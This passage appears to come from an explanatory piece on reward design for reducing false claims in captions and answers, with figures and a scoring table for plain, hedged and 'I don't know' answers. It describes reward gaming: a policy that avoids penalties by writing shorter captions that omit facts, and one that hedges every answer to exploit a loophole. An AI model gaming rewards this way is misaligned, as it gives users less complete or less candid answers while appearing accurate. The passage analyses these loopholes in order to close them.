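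A model can also avoid penalties for false claims by saying less. In the same experiments, a reward based on one overall score quickly reduced false claims in captions, but the captions also became much shorter and left out more of what was in the image. Scoring claims separately made this trade-off easier to control but did not remove it. When the developers raised the penalty for serious errors in two steps, false claims fell from 2.18 to 1.60 and then 1.32 per caption, while missing facts rose from 0.49 to 0.76 and then 0.92. These figures exclude the formula for ambiguous phrases.

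The abstention reward has a similar loophole. Suppose the policy writes "I think it was Arthur James Whitlock". If the marker gives full credit when the name is right and treats the answer as "I don't know" when it is wrong, hedging never lowers the reward, so the policy should hedge every answer. If the marker ignores the hedge, expressing doubt has no effect on the reward, so the policy isn't trained to do it.

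A hedged answer therefore needs its own pair of scores, with a smaller reward for being right and a smaller penalty for being wrong than a confident answer gets. The figures below are one possible choice when λ is 4.

| Answer | If right | If wrong | Best when the chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | +1 | −4 | above 87.5% |
| Hedged | +0.5 | −0.5 | between 50% and 87.5% |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | below 50% |

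These scores rank right and wrong answers, with and without a hedge, in the order that Fein and colleagues want from a reward model. They also remove the advantage of hedging everything, because an answer with a 95 per cent chance of being right scores 0.75 on average if stated plainly and 0.45 if hedged. A developer could use more than one level of hedge, so that "probably" and "I'm really not sure" score highest at different levels of confidence. The scheme still requires someone to check whether Whitlock designed the library.
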